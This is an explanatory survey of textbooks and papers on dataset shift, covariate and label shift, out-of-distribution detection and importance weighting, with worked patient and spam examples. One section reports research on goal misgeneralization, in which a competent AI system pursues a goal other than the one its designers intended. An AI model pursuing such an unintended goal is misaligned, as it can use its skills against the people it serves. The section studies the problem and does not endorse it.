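# Textbooks and Surveys on Dataset Shift and Out-of-Distribution Detection

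## What is dataset shift, and which texts teach it?

Dataset shift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A model is a function that a program fits to examples. Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph or a patient's age, with an output y, such as the animal in the photograph or whether the patient is ill. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every such pair, and under dataset shift it differs between training and use. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues that gave the subject its name, gives the common example of a spam filter that took years to build and may by then miss new kinds of spam.

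### The assumption that shift breaks

Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). A developer wants a model f with low risk, R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], which is the average loss L over all the cases the model could meet. Nobody can compute that average, so developers minimise the empirical risk, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), which is the average loss on n training examples. This works because, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains, the empirical risk converges to the true risk given enough examples from the same distribution. A held-out test set gives a reliable estimate for the same reason. If new cases come from a different distribution, the average still converges, but to the risk under the old distribution, so a good test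 score doesn't guarantee good performance on the new cases. Tamang and colleagues describe the harm as lost accuracy, which they consider serious in medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles.

A seminar description from the Technion in Israel calls the assumption unlikely to hold in virtually any realistic application. Sometimes it fails because of how people collected the data. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wasted a lot of money developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been useless on real patients.

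In other cases, the world changes after training, sometimes because of the model itself. The same section gives the example of a lender whose model has learned to associate Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant starts wearing Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

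p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

The first version starts from how common each input is and then asks how likely each output is for that input. The second starts from how common each output is and asks what inputs go with it. The main types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put:

- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input.)
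- Label shift: the distribution of outputs p(y) changes, while p(x|y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: the relation p(y|x) itself changes.

Suppose a model predicts illness from age alone. Half of the training patients are old. In the training data, 10% of young patients and 40% of old patients are ill, so 25% are ill overall. The model is then used in one of three places. In a retirement town, 80% of patients are old, but the risk at each age is unchanged. A research hospital recruits one healthy volunteer for every ill patient, choosing at random among the ill and among the healthy. In another town, the age mix matches the training data, but a vaccine has halved the risk for old patients.

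| | Share old | Share ill | p(ill\|old) | p(ill\|young) | p(old\|ill) | p(old\|healthy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 25% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Retirement town (covariate shift) | 80% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Research hospital (label shift) | 60% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vaccine (concept shift) | 50% | 15% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The hospital's figures follow from Bayes' rule. Of 100 people there, 50 are ill, and 80% of those (40) are old. The other 50 are healthy, and 40% of those (20) are old. So 40 of the 60 old people are ill, which is a risk of 0.67, but the model still predicts 0.40.

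Accuracy is a poor guide to the effects of these shifts. If the model calls a patient ill only when its risk estimate exceeds 0.50, it calls nobody ill, because its highest estimate is 0.40. Calling nobody ill is correct for 75% of the training patients, 66% of those in the retirement town and 50% of those at the hospital. At the hospital, calling only the old patients ill would have been correct for 70%. In the vaccinated town accuracy rises to 85%, even though the model's risk estimate for every old patient is now twice the true risk.

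Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tie these definitions to cause and effect. In some problems the inputs determine the class, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In others the class produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms. They allow covariate shift only where inputs determine the class, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, only where the class produces the inputs. The idea is that the factor describing the causal mechanism is the most likely to stay fixed when the surroundings change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also note that selecting people by class alone can produce label shift, so it can occur even in the patient example, where age contributes to illness and not the reverse.

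An epidemic is the more natural case. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January, the detector suddenly classifies 5% of patients as positive. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, so p(x|y) is unchanged, but a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have it. They suspect the true rate is above 5%, because the model still relies on the old base rate when an image is unclear.

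Moreno-Torres and colleagues add a condition to concept shift that many other writers drop. The starting factor, p(x) or p(y), must stay fixed while the relation between x and y changes. Without this condition, label shift would usually count as concept shift too. At the research hospital, for example, p(ill|old) also changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases where both factors change, calling them "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Throughout, they describe the harm as a classifier making more mistakes.

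### The same words for different things

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their survey because the field's vocabulary was inconsistent. They found "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" all in use for roughly the same subject, and one definition of covariate shift under which p(y|x) changes, although most authors hold it fixed. But their closing summary contradicts their own earlier definition of prior probability shift, or label shift, by defining it as a change in p(y) with p(y|x) unchanged. This mistaken formula makes label shift a case of covariate shift. If the risk of illness at each age is fixed and the share of ill people still changes, the age mix must have changed, as in the retirement town. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) contains the same formula.

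Texts differ in what they call the arrival of classes that were absent from training. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "semantic (label) shift". Tamang and colleagues use "concept/semantic shift", but their formula covers any change in p(y|x), so the research hospital would count even though nobody there has a new disease. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula for label shift, but the picture beside it adds a new class. An unseen class cannot be label shift in the strict sense, which requires p(x|y) to stay the same, because the training data hold no p(x|y) for that class. Lipton and colleagues exclude unseen classes, since their method requires every class that occurs in use to occur in training. The names are used inconsistently, so an author's formula is a safer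 guide to what is meant.

Real shifts can also combine types. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), covariate and label shift are still the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but critics find each too narrow on its own. The paper studies a broader class of shifts that can arise when one of these follows the other, as would happen if the research hospital were in the retirement town.

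### Correcting a shift, detecting one, and spotting a strange input

Texts under the heading of dataset shift deal with several different jobs, and a tool for one may be no help with another.

Correction means changing the model, or its training, so that it predicts well on the new population. Usually the developer has labelled training data but only unlabelled new data. Lipton and colleagues call correction impossible in this case without assumptions about what the two populations share. The patient example shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If a clinic knows only that 80% of its new patients are old and assumes covariate shift, it concludes that 34% are ill. If it instead assumes label shift, it solves 0.8π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.8 for the share of ill people, π, and gets 1, meaning that everybody is ill. The ages alone don't show which assumption is right, although here the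 absurd answer would show that label shift is wrong.

Detecting that a population has shifted requires comparing groups. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) use a two-sample test, which checks whether a batch of earlier inputs and a batch of new ones could have come from the same distribution. If half of a clinic's training patients were old, a single old patient is not unusual. But if 16 of the next 20 patients are old, the distribution has probably changed, because an even age mix would produce at least 16 only about 0.6% of the time.

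Images have too many dimensions for such a simple count, so Rabanser and colleagues (2018) first shrink them, for instance by running each image through a trained classifier and keeping only the output probabilities. One of their tests then compares the old and new values of each output separately. It reports a shift if the smallest p-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of outputs, which is 0.005 for ten classes. Testing classifier outputs worked best across the shifts they simulated on small images. In 2025, Tamang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet definitively established best practice for such data.

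Rabanser and colleagues worry most about silent failure, where a model gets worse and nobody notices. They also point out that many shifts are harmless, so detecting a shift doesn't show whether it hurts the model. To find out, they suggest having someone label the new examples that look least like the old data and checking how the model does on those. They say their method cannot decide whether a given example is in or out of distribution, and that with only one new example the problem becomes anomaly detection, the search for data points that deviate markedly from what is normal.

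Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection checks whether a single input differs from the training data. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should reject the photo, but without a detector it will label it as some dish. One selfie among ten thousand food photos would barely change the result of a test on the whole batch. Yang and colleagues stress the danger of a driving system that fails to hand control to a human when it encounters something absent from its training data.

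Which inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's purpose. In most work on OOD detection, the goal is to detect new classes, and the model should still handle a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. For medical images, Yang and colleagues accept a stricter rule under which the model declines any input that departs from its training data.

Neither kind of detector would detect the shift in the vaccinated town, because its age mix is the same as before and none of its patients is unusual. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect this change from the pictures alone, without new labels.

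### When the goal fails to carry over

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system keeps its capabilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The paper gives humans as an example. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people care more about stand-ins such as food and love, and pursue them skilfully even when this leads to no children.

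In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specified the goal correctly. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" in the same sense. The potential harm is far more serious than a drop in accuracy. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system risks only accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Shah and colleagues worry that much more powerful systems could cause a catastrophe this way.

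### What there is to read

The specialist books are for researchers and advanced students. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) is an edited volume that grew out of a 2006 workshop. In its opening chapter, Amos Storkey sorts shift into six types. *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Sugiyama and Kawanabe, 2012) is a monograph entirely on covariate shift.

Surveys are for people who need an overview of the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote theirs in 2012 for practitioners and for researchers new to the topic. Yang and colleagues wrote theirs in 2021, and *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) extends it to models that handle images and text together. Tamang and colleagues (2025) try to cover both shifted inputs and new classes. Tutorials are a quicker introduction and often include slides or code. Benchmark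 papers such as *OpenOOD* (2022) are for people who want to compare a method they have built with others on the same data.

Most students will meet the subject, if at all, in a general textbook. *Primary textbooks*, the reading list for an MIT graduate course, is built around Kevin Murphy's two volumes of 2022 and 2023 and also recommends Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2022). Murphy's later volume, *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023), has a chapter called "Beyond the iid assumption". Chip Huyen's *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (2022) is a better choice for engineers. It grew out of course notes that discuss shift alongside the causes of system failure.

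Most of the professional guidance and AI safety courses date from the 2020s. The guidance is for people who rely on models without building them, especially clinicians, and the courses are for newcomers who want to know how advanced systems might go wrong. The courses' focus is close to that of *distributional shifts*, an undated entry on the forum LessWrong, which connects the i.i.d. assumption to inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on.

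## What does the 2009 book Dataset Shift in Machine Learning teach?

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the oldest of the specialist books, came from a workshop at the 2006 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop's title, "Learning When Test and Training Inputs Have Different Distributions", is a fair description of covariate shift, which also takes up most of the book. The four editors were Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and Anton Schwaighofer of Microsoft, Masashi Sugiyama of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Neil Lawrence of the University of Manchester.

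*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* has eleven chapters in four parts. The introduction has one chapter on the types of shift and one on philosophy. The second part has three chapters on theory, and the third has five on algorithms. The last part is a few pages of personal comments by contributors. Four of the five algorithm chapters concern importance weights, which make a training example count for more if inputs like it are common in the new data.

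The book from Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues is short, at 229 pages, but hard. Readers need university-level probability and linear algebra. They also need some familiarity with support vector machines, which separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible, and with Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over possible curves. In the opening chapter, Storkey refers readers new to Gaussian processes to another textbook.

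### Storkey's six types

Storkey starts with practical problems. In one, a camera company has pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for other makes. In another, a country wants to copy a neighbour's measure against underage drinking. He argues that the right response to a change depends on how the data came about, so he draws a causal diagram for each type of shift. An arrow from x to y means the output depends on the input, and he darkens whichever part of the diagram varies between training and use.

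| Type | Causal diagram | What changes | An example from Storkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x → y | How common each input is | A smoking ban changes people's habits |
| Prior probability shift (label shift) | y → x | How common each output is | The share of spam in incoming email changes |
| Sample selection bias | x and y → selection | Who gets into the training data | Busy commuters refuse to answer a survey |
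| Imbalanced data | y → selection | The developer discards common cases on purpose | Few borrowers default |
| Domain shift | true quantity → x and y | How x measures the true quantity | Inflation changes what a sum of money is worth |
| Source component shift | hidden source → x and y | The mix of sources | Different students use a university network at different times of year |

The types overlap because Storkey sorts them by cause. If a person's chance of selection depends only on x, selection bias reduces to covariate shift. Imbalanced data is selection bias of a known size. Storkey doesn't list concept shift separately, but several of the causes produce it. For example, when a company switches its records from yen to dollars, every rule linking recorded prices to sales stops working, even though customers haven't changed. The vaccinated town from the earlier example would be a source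 component shift, with vaccinated and unvaccinated people as the hidden sources. However, nobody in the training data had the vaccine, so those data contain no information about vaccinated people.

Storkey suspects that source component shift is the most common type, and he divides it into three kinds. In mixture component shift, each example comes from a single unrecorded source, such as one of several factories, and the proportions of the sources change. In mixing component shift, each measurement is an average over the sources. Factor component shift changes the strength of influences that act on every example. He adds that in a mixture, changes in proportion matter least when the sources are easy to tell apart. If two factories' products never look alike, the input already shows which factory made each one, so a change in the mix doesn't affect the prediction.

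Students who follow the algebra should know about a slip in equation 1.13, on selection bias. With v = 1 meaning that an example gets into the training data, Storkey writes:

p(y, x | v = 1) = p(v = 1 | y, x) p(y|x) p(x)

The right-hand side is the probability that an example has these values and is selected. The distribution among selected examples is that probability divided by p(v = 1), the overall share selected. Suppose 25% of people are ill, and 20% of the ill and 60% of the healthy answer a questionnaire. The equation as printed gives 0.05 for the ill and 0.45 for the healthy, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. Dividing both by 0.5 gives the correct shares among those who answered, 10% and 90%.

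In chapter 3, Matthias Hein keeps the missing factor and asks when selection bias changes a classifier's decisions as well as its probabilities. In the questionnaire, ill people are a third as likely to answer, so the odds of illness among those who answer are a third of the true odds. This changes the classifier's decisions for groups near the decision boundary. A group with a true risk of 90% appears to have a risk of 75%, so the classifier still calls its members ill, which is right for most of them. A group with a true risk of 60% appears to have a risk of 33%, so the classifier calls its members healthy and gets most of them wrong.

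Models trained on deliberately selected data also need correcting. Suppose 1% of borrowers default, and a bank trains a model on all the defaulters and an equal number of other borrowers. If the model then gives an applicant a 90% chance of default, the odds of 9 to 1 must be divided by 99, which gives a corrected risk of about 8%. Storkey observes that practitioners often skip this step, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier seems to work better. He explains that skipping it amounts to treating a missed default as worse than a false alarm, by whatever ratio the balancing happened to produce.

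### Does covariate shift need a correction?

Storkey's most contested argument is that covariate shift needs no correction if the conditional model p(y|x) is true. In his example, a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. After a ban, many people smoke less, but a person whose habits stay the same has the same risk as before, ignoring passive smoking, so the prediction for that person should not change. Giving some training examples less weight would only make a Gaussian process less certain.

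The condition is demanding, as an example by Takafumi Kanamori and Hidetoshi Shimodaira in chapter 6 shows. The true relation is the curve y = x³ − x plus noise, and the developer fits a straight line. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. In use, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3. For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best line equals the average slope of the curve, 3(mean² + variance) − 1, which is +0.5 in training and −0.73 in use. The best line for the training data therefore slopes the wrong way in use, even though p(y|x) has not changed.

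Storkey accepts that weighting helps in cases like this. He sees the gain as computational, because weighting lets a simple model focus on the region that matters, whereas a richer model could fit all the data. This is right in principle, but it assumes the developer has enough data to fit the richer model.

In chapter 4, Lars Kai Hansen points out that if a model is too simple to follow the true curve, a covariate shift can have the same effect as a change in the whole relation between inputs and outputs. He simulated a case with 1,000 examples from before the shift and 10 from after it. Keeping the line fitted to the new data close to the old line improved predictions when the inputs had moved a little. After a larger move, it was no better than ignoring the old data, and sometimes worse.

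### Green, grue and the limits of past data

Both sides of this argument assume that p(y|x) carries over to new cases. In chapter 2, the philosopher David Corfield asks what justifies this assumption. Philosophers call extending an observed regularity to other times and places "projection", and they call a property "projectable" if people can do this with confidence.

Corfield explains the problem through Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from 1955. Goodman invents the word "grue", which applies to anything observed before some time t if it is green, and to anything else if it is blue. Suppose that every emerald observed before t was green. Then every one was also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first observed after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

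Goodman argued that "grue" is not inherently more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" mean blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for that person the definition of "green" mentions a time. Goodman concluded that "green" is established in the language because people have used it to make successful predictions.

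Corfield thinks the problem involves more than vocabulary. People reject "grue" because nothing they know about minerals or optics suggests that a stone's colour depends on when it was first seen. Sometimes, though, background knowledge favours the rule that mentions time. For example, every leaf someone sees from May to July may be green, but nobody expects the same in November.

In machine learning, t is the moment when training ends. Two rules can agree on every training example and every held-out example from the same period, yet give different predictions on new data. No amount of testing on the old data can distinguish them. Corfield points out that if time and place count as inputs, all learning faces covariate shift.

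His own example is a set of handwritten digits in which the top-left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. Most people would ignore that pixel because they know something about handwriting. If they saw the same numbers without knowing what they measured, they would be much less sure. He wants researchers to find ways of building such knowledge into algorithms. One piece of knowledge he mentions is that removing a single pixel from the image of a letter shouldn't make it look like another letter, whereas losing a small part of the spoken word "nineteen" can make it sound like "ninety".

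### An adversary who deletes features

Amir Globerson, Choon Hui Teo, Alex Smola and Sam Roweis turn that idea into a method in chapter 10. They begin with an ordinary linear support vector machine, which gives each feature, such as a word or pixel, a weight and sums the weighted features into a score, w·x. If y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate email, the loss on one example is max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero only when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

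Globerson and his co-authors then imagine an adversary who may set K features of every training example to zero. The developer chooses the weights to make the loss small, and the adversary chooses the deletions to make it large:

min over w, max over α: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ)))

Each αᵢ is a list of zeros and ones whose K ones mark the deleted features, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The term ½‖w‖² discourages large weights, and C sets how much the losses count relative to that term. This is a minimax problem because it minimises the worst case.

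There are too many possible deletions to try them all, but the worst one is easy to find. For given weights, the adversary removes the K features that contribute most to the right answer. Suppose a spam email contains three suspicious words with weights 2.0, 0.3 and 0.3. Its score is 2.6 and its loss is zero. If K is 1, the adversary deletes the word with weight 2.0, leaving a score of 0.6 and a loss of 0.4. With weights of 0.8 each, the score would fall from 2.4 to 1.6 and the loss would still be zero. Training against the adversary therefore spreads the weight over many features. The problem is also convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

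The most realistic test was spam filtering. The training set held 4,000 emails from a single inbox, and the test set held 7,500 from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The new method classified 86.63% of the test emails correctly, against 77.20% for the ordinary support vector machine, so it made about 41% fewer mistakes. The team deleted no words from the test emails, so the method had to handle natural differences between inboxes. They used a separate tuning dataset to set K at 14.

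The result is impressive for such a small change to the method, but it comes from one dataset and a comparison with only one other method, which did not account for shift. Globerson and his co-authors also note that spammers have other tricks, such as misspelling words or adding innocent ones. Linear spam filters of this kind are now obsolete, but the minimax idea is still used in adversarial training, where developers train neural networks on the most harmful input changes they can find.

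Covariate shift, the term in the chapter's title, doesn't quite describe this problem. Once a spammer removes a telltale word, the message may match one that was harmless in the training data. The same x then has a different y, so p(y|x) has changed. Storkey's domain shift, where the recorded input is an altered version of an underlying one, is a closer fit.

### Five contributors, writing separately

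Chapter 11 consists of comments by five contributors, who each wrote without knowing what the others were writing. The editors warn that it is therefore not a discussion, but it is the best place in the book to learn what the specialists disagreed about.

Shimodaira, who coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of a 2000 paper, recalls later changing subjects, partly because he had no good application for covariate shift. He agrees that a correctly specified model makes correcting for the shift unnecessary. But in his newer field, the study of evolutionary trees, models are always considerably wrong, and he thinks practitioners will keep using simple ones because they want to interpret the results.

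Sugiyama argues that weights are indispensable for choosing a model under covariate shift, even if the model finally chosen is flexible enough not to need them. A model that is too flexible fits the noise in its training data, so a developer has to compare several models and pick one of suitable complexity. Some of the candidates will be too simple, and for those, ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, gives a biased estimate of error.

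Arthur Gretton saw less benefit from weighting the training data. With plenty of data and careful cross-validation, he found that it made fairly little difference and did not always help. He expects larger benefits when someone deliberately picks a simpler model, for instance to make brain-scan results easier to interpret. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) report the same pattern in their chapter, with the largest and most consistent gains for models simpler than the data might suggest.

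Sugiyama and Gretton agree on the theory, since both expect weights to matter when the model is too simple. They differ on how much this matters to a careful developer with plenty of data. Sugiyama soundly argues that ordinary cross-validation can mislead, but Gretton's experience suggests that it often does little harm, so "indispensable" looks too strong as a description of practice.

Storkey thinks the main difficulty is knowing which shifts are possible. If any shift were possible, the training data could bear any relation to the new data and would be useless. Unlabelled new inputs alone give a developer very little information, so he recommends getting some labelled examples from the new setting, or training data from several settings that show how the data tend to vary. Only the most foolhardy practitioner, he writes, would use a correction without checking it on the new population.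 In chapter 1 he adds that a method built to handle shift can do worse than an ordinary one if no shift has occurred.

In the most radical criticism, Shai Ben-David calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the labelling functions, the rules that might connect inputs to labels. He imagines a training sample in which every label is 1 and a test sample in which every label is 0. These samples are compatible with covariate shift, even though the relation between x and y seems to have changed completely.

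To see why, suppose the inputs are whole numbers. The training inputs are 3, 17 and 41, all labelled 1, and the test inputs are 8, 20 and 36, all labelled 0. The same rule, "odd numbers are 1 and even numbers are 0", fits both samples. Only the inputs change, from odd to even, so this is covariate shift by definition. A learner who has seen only the training data would reasonably predict 1 for every test input, and all three predictions would be wrong.

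Now suppose the learner knows that the true rule is a cut-off, with all the 1s on one side and all the 0s on the other. Since 3 and 41 both have the label 1, every number between them must too, so the learner can confidently predict 1 for 8, 20 and 36. If those labels turn out to be 0, the relation must have changed. The covariate shift assumption is now informative, but only because the rule is restricted.

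Weighting the training examples can't help in the odd-and-even case, because none of them resemble the new ones. Steffen Bickel and his co-authors acknowledge in chapter 9 that when the two sets of inputs don't overlap at all, their method's choice of classifier depends entirely on prior assumptions. Goodman's emeralds pose the same problem, with "before t" and "after t" in place of odd and even.

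Ben-David's objection is weaker where inputs repeat. If a model uses only two age groups, as in the earlier patient example, old patients appear in both populations, so researchers could check the assumption that their risk stays the same. He has in mind cases such as images, where the same input almost never occurs twice. Every learning method restricts the rules it can learn, so his complaint is mostly that researchers fail to state the restriction and then credit the covariate shift assumption for results that depend on the restriction.

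### The book as a course text

Storkey's opening chapter has aged best. He uses diagrams to teach students to ask what caused a change before choosing a correction, and his advice to collect some labels from the new setting is still sound. Corfield's chapter and the closing comments have also aged well because they deal more with assumptions than algorithms. The three chapters total about 40 pages, which a student could read in a week.

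The rest is a research collection. It has no exercises, and the notation varies from chapter to chapter despite a shared list of symbols at the back. Misprints could confuse a beginner. Besides the one in equation 1.13, there is one in Definition 5.9 of Ben-David's theory chapter, which adds a classifier's test error to itself, although the proof that follows requires the training error plus the test error.

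The book also predates the rise of deep learning, and it mostly covers linear models, kernel methods and Gaussian processes. It does not cover systems that make a series of decisions, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The closest topic it covers is active learning, in which a developer chooses which inputs to have labelled.

*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* contains almost nothing on OOD detection. The closest material is a short section on novelty detection by Gretton and his co-authors, who describe a support vector machine that learns from one class of data and flags inputs in regions of low density. They also point out that which inputs count as novel can depend on how someone records them, a problem that still deserves a place in any course. If a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, no value stands out. But if someone squares every measurement,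 results near 1 lie in the region of lowest density, even though the things being measured haven't changed. To address this, Gretton and his co-authors judge novelty against a chosen reference distribution.

The harms the contributors describe are inaccurate predictions and mistaken conclusions. The editors' main example is the ageing spam filter. Storkey describes health officials who introduce a programme in the regions with the highest rates of an illness. Some of those regions had high rates by chance, so their rates would tend to fall at the next count even if the programme did nothing, and the officials may credit the programme for the fall. No chapter deals with systems that act on goals of their own, so the book does not consider whether a competent system might pursue the wrong goal.

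## When can reweighting the training data correct for shift?

Two 2012 books co-written by Masashi Sugiyama teach importance weighting more cohesively than the 2009 collection. In *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Sugiyama and Kawanabe spend 261 pages on covariate shift, including how to fit models, choose between them and estimate the weights. Their applications include brain–computer interfaces and predicting people's ages from photographs taken in changing light. They describe the harm of shift as larger prediction errors.

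*Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) focuses on one step of reweighting, estimating the ratio of two probability densities, and treats shift as one of its many uses. In his *Foreword* (2012) to the book, Thomas Dietterich even writes that virtually all machine learning problems can be solved by estimating such ratios. Sugiyama and Kawanabe is a better starting point for a reader who only wants to correct a shift. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of free slides, is a quicker introduction to reweighting and ratio estimation.

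### Why weighting works

A developer wants to know a model's risk in a new population but has labels only from the old one. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in both, so the developer can multiply and divide by p_train(x):

R_test(f) = Σ L(f(x), y) p_test(x) p(y|x)
= Σ [p_test(x) / p_train(x)] L(f(x), y) p_train(x) p(y|x)
= E_train[w(x) L(f(x), y)], where w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

The sums run over all pairs of x and y, and integrals replace them for continuous inputs. The last line is an average over the training distribution, so the developer can estimate it from training examples. To train a model for the new population, the developer minimises (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) instead of the ordinary empirical risk.

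In the patient example, 20 of the 100 training patients are old and ill and 5 are young and ill, so a model that calls nobody ill makes 25 mistakes. In the retirement town, 80% of patients are old instead of 50%, so old patients get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and young ones get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted count is 20 × 1.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 34 mistakes per 100, which is how many the model actually makes in the town.

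The derivation holds only if p(y|x) stays the same. In the vaccinated town, p(y|x) changes but the age mix does not, so every weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the outdated model unchanged.

The training distribution must also cover the support of the test distribution. If a fifth of the new patients were children and the training data contained none, no choice of weights could include them, and the weighted average would omit a fifth of the new cases. Sugiyama and Kawanabe's opening chapter, *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, includes this condition but may confuse a careful reader, because its main example has test points "outside the training region". An earlier paper, *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007), explains in a footnote that "extrapolation" here means predicting where training examples are few, not where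 there are none.

### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the estimate depend on fewer examples. If each example's loss has the same variance, a weighted average is as precise as an unweighted average of

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

examples. This is the effective sample size. In the retirement town, 50 old and 50 young training patients give 100² / (50 × 1.6² + 50 × 0.4²) = 10,000/136, or about 74. The developer has lost the equivalent of 26 patients, which is a fair price for an unbiased answer.

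The effective sample size after reweighting falls quickly as the shift grows. Suppose a single input follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and its mean moves from 0 in training to m in use. The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). Over the training distribution, the weight averages 1 and its square averages exp(m²), so the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by exp(−m²). For 1,000 training examples, that is about 370 at m = 1 and 18 at m = 2.

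With many inputs, even a tiny shift in each greatly reduces the share. If 100 independent inputs each move by 0.2, the share is exp(−100 × 0.04), which is again 1.8%. This is one reason weighting raw images rarely works.

These figures assume the developer knows the exact weights, so better estimation cannot improve them. The effective sample size that a developer calculates from real data can also be too high. At m = 3, a thousand examples are worth about an eighth of one example in theory, but the formula for n_eff never gives less than 1. The few inputs that would have received enormous weights are probably missing from the sample.

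In the normal example, the weight also grows without limit as x increases. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier theory assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly, and develops an estimator for unbounded weights. Large weights cause problems in practice, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites work showing that they also weaken the theoretical guarantees on a model's error.

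### Flattening the weights

Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the full density ratio is the best weight when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship and the sample is large enough. For smaller samples, Shimodaira proposed raising the ratio to a power λ between 0, which weights every example equally, and 1, which keeps the full ratio.

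In the normal example, flattening the weights with power λ trains the model for a population with mean λm instead of m, and the effective share becomes exp(−λ²m²). At m = 2, choosing λ = 0.5 raises the share from 1.8% to 37%, but the model is then trained for a population whose mean is only halfway to the target's.

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, compare this with a later alternative, relative weights, which replace the denominator with a mixture of the two densities:

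w_λ(x) = p_test(x) / [(1 − λ) p_train(x) + λ p_test(x)]

A relative weight can never exceed 1/λ. Students should watch the notation, because λ now runs the other way: λ = 0 gives the full ratio and λ = 1 gives equal weights. Here is what each scheme does to the 100 training patients when their new home is the retirement town:

| Scheme | Weight if old | Weight if young | Old share after weighting | Effective sample size |
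|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 67% | 90 |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.57 | 68% | 88 |
| Full ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 | 80% | 74 |

According to Kimura and Hino, shift does harm by making the error measured in training a biased estimate of the error in use. Both compromises bring back some of that bias in exchange for stability.

### Choosing a model under shift

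Ordinary cross-validation is unsuitable for choosing λ because it measures errors in the training population. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller correct this by weighting the validation errors too, averaging w(x)L(f(x), y) over each held-out part of the training data.

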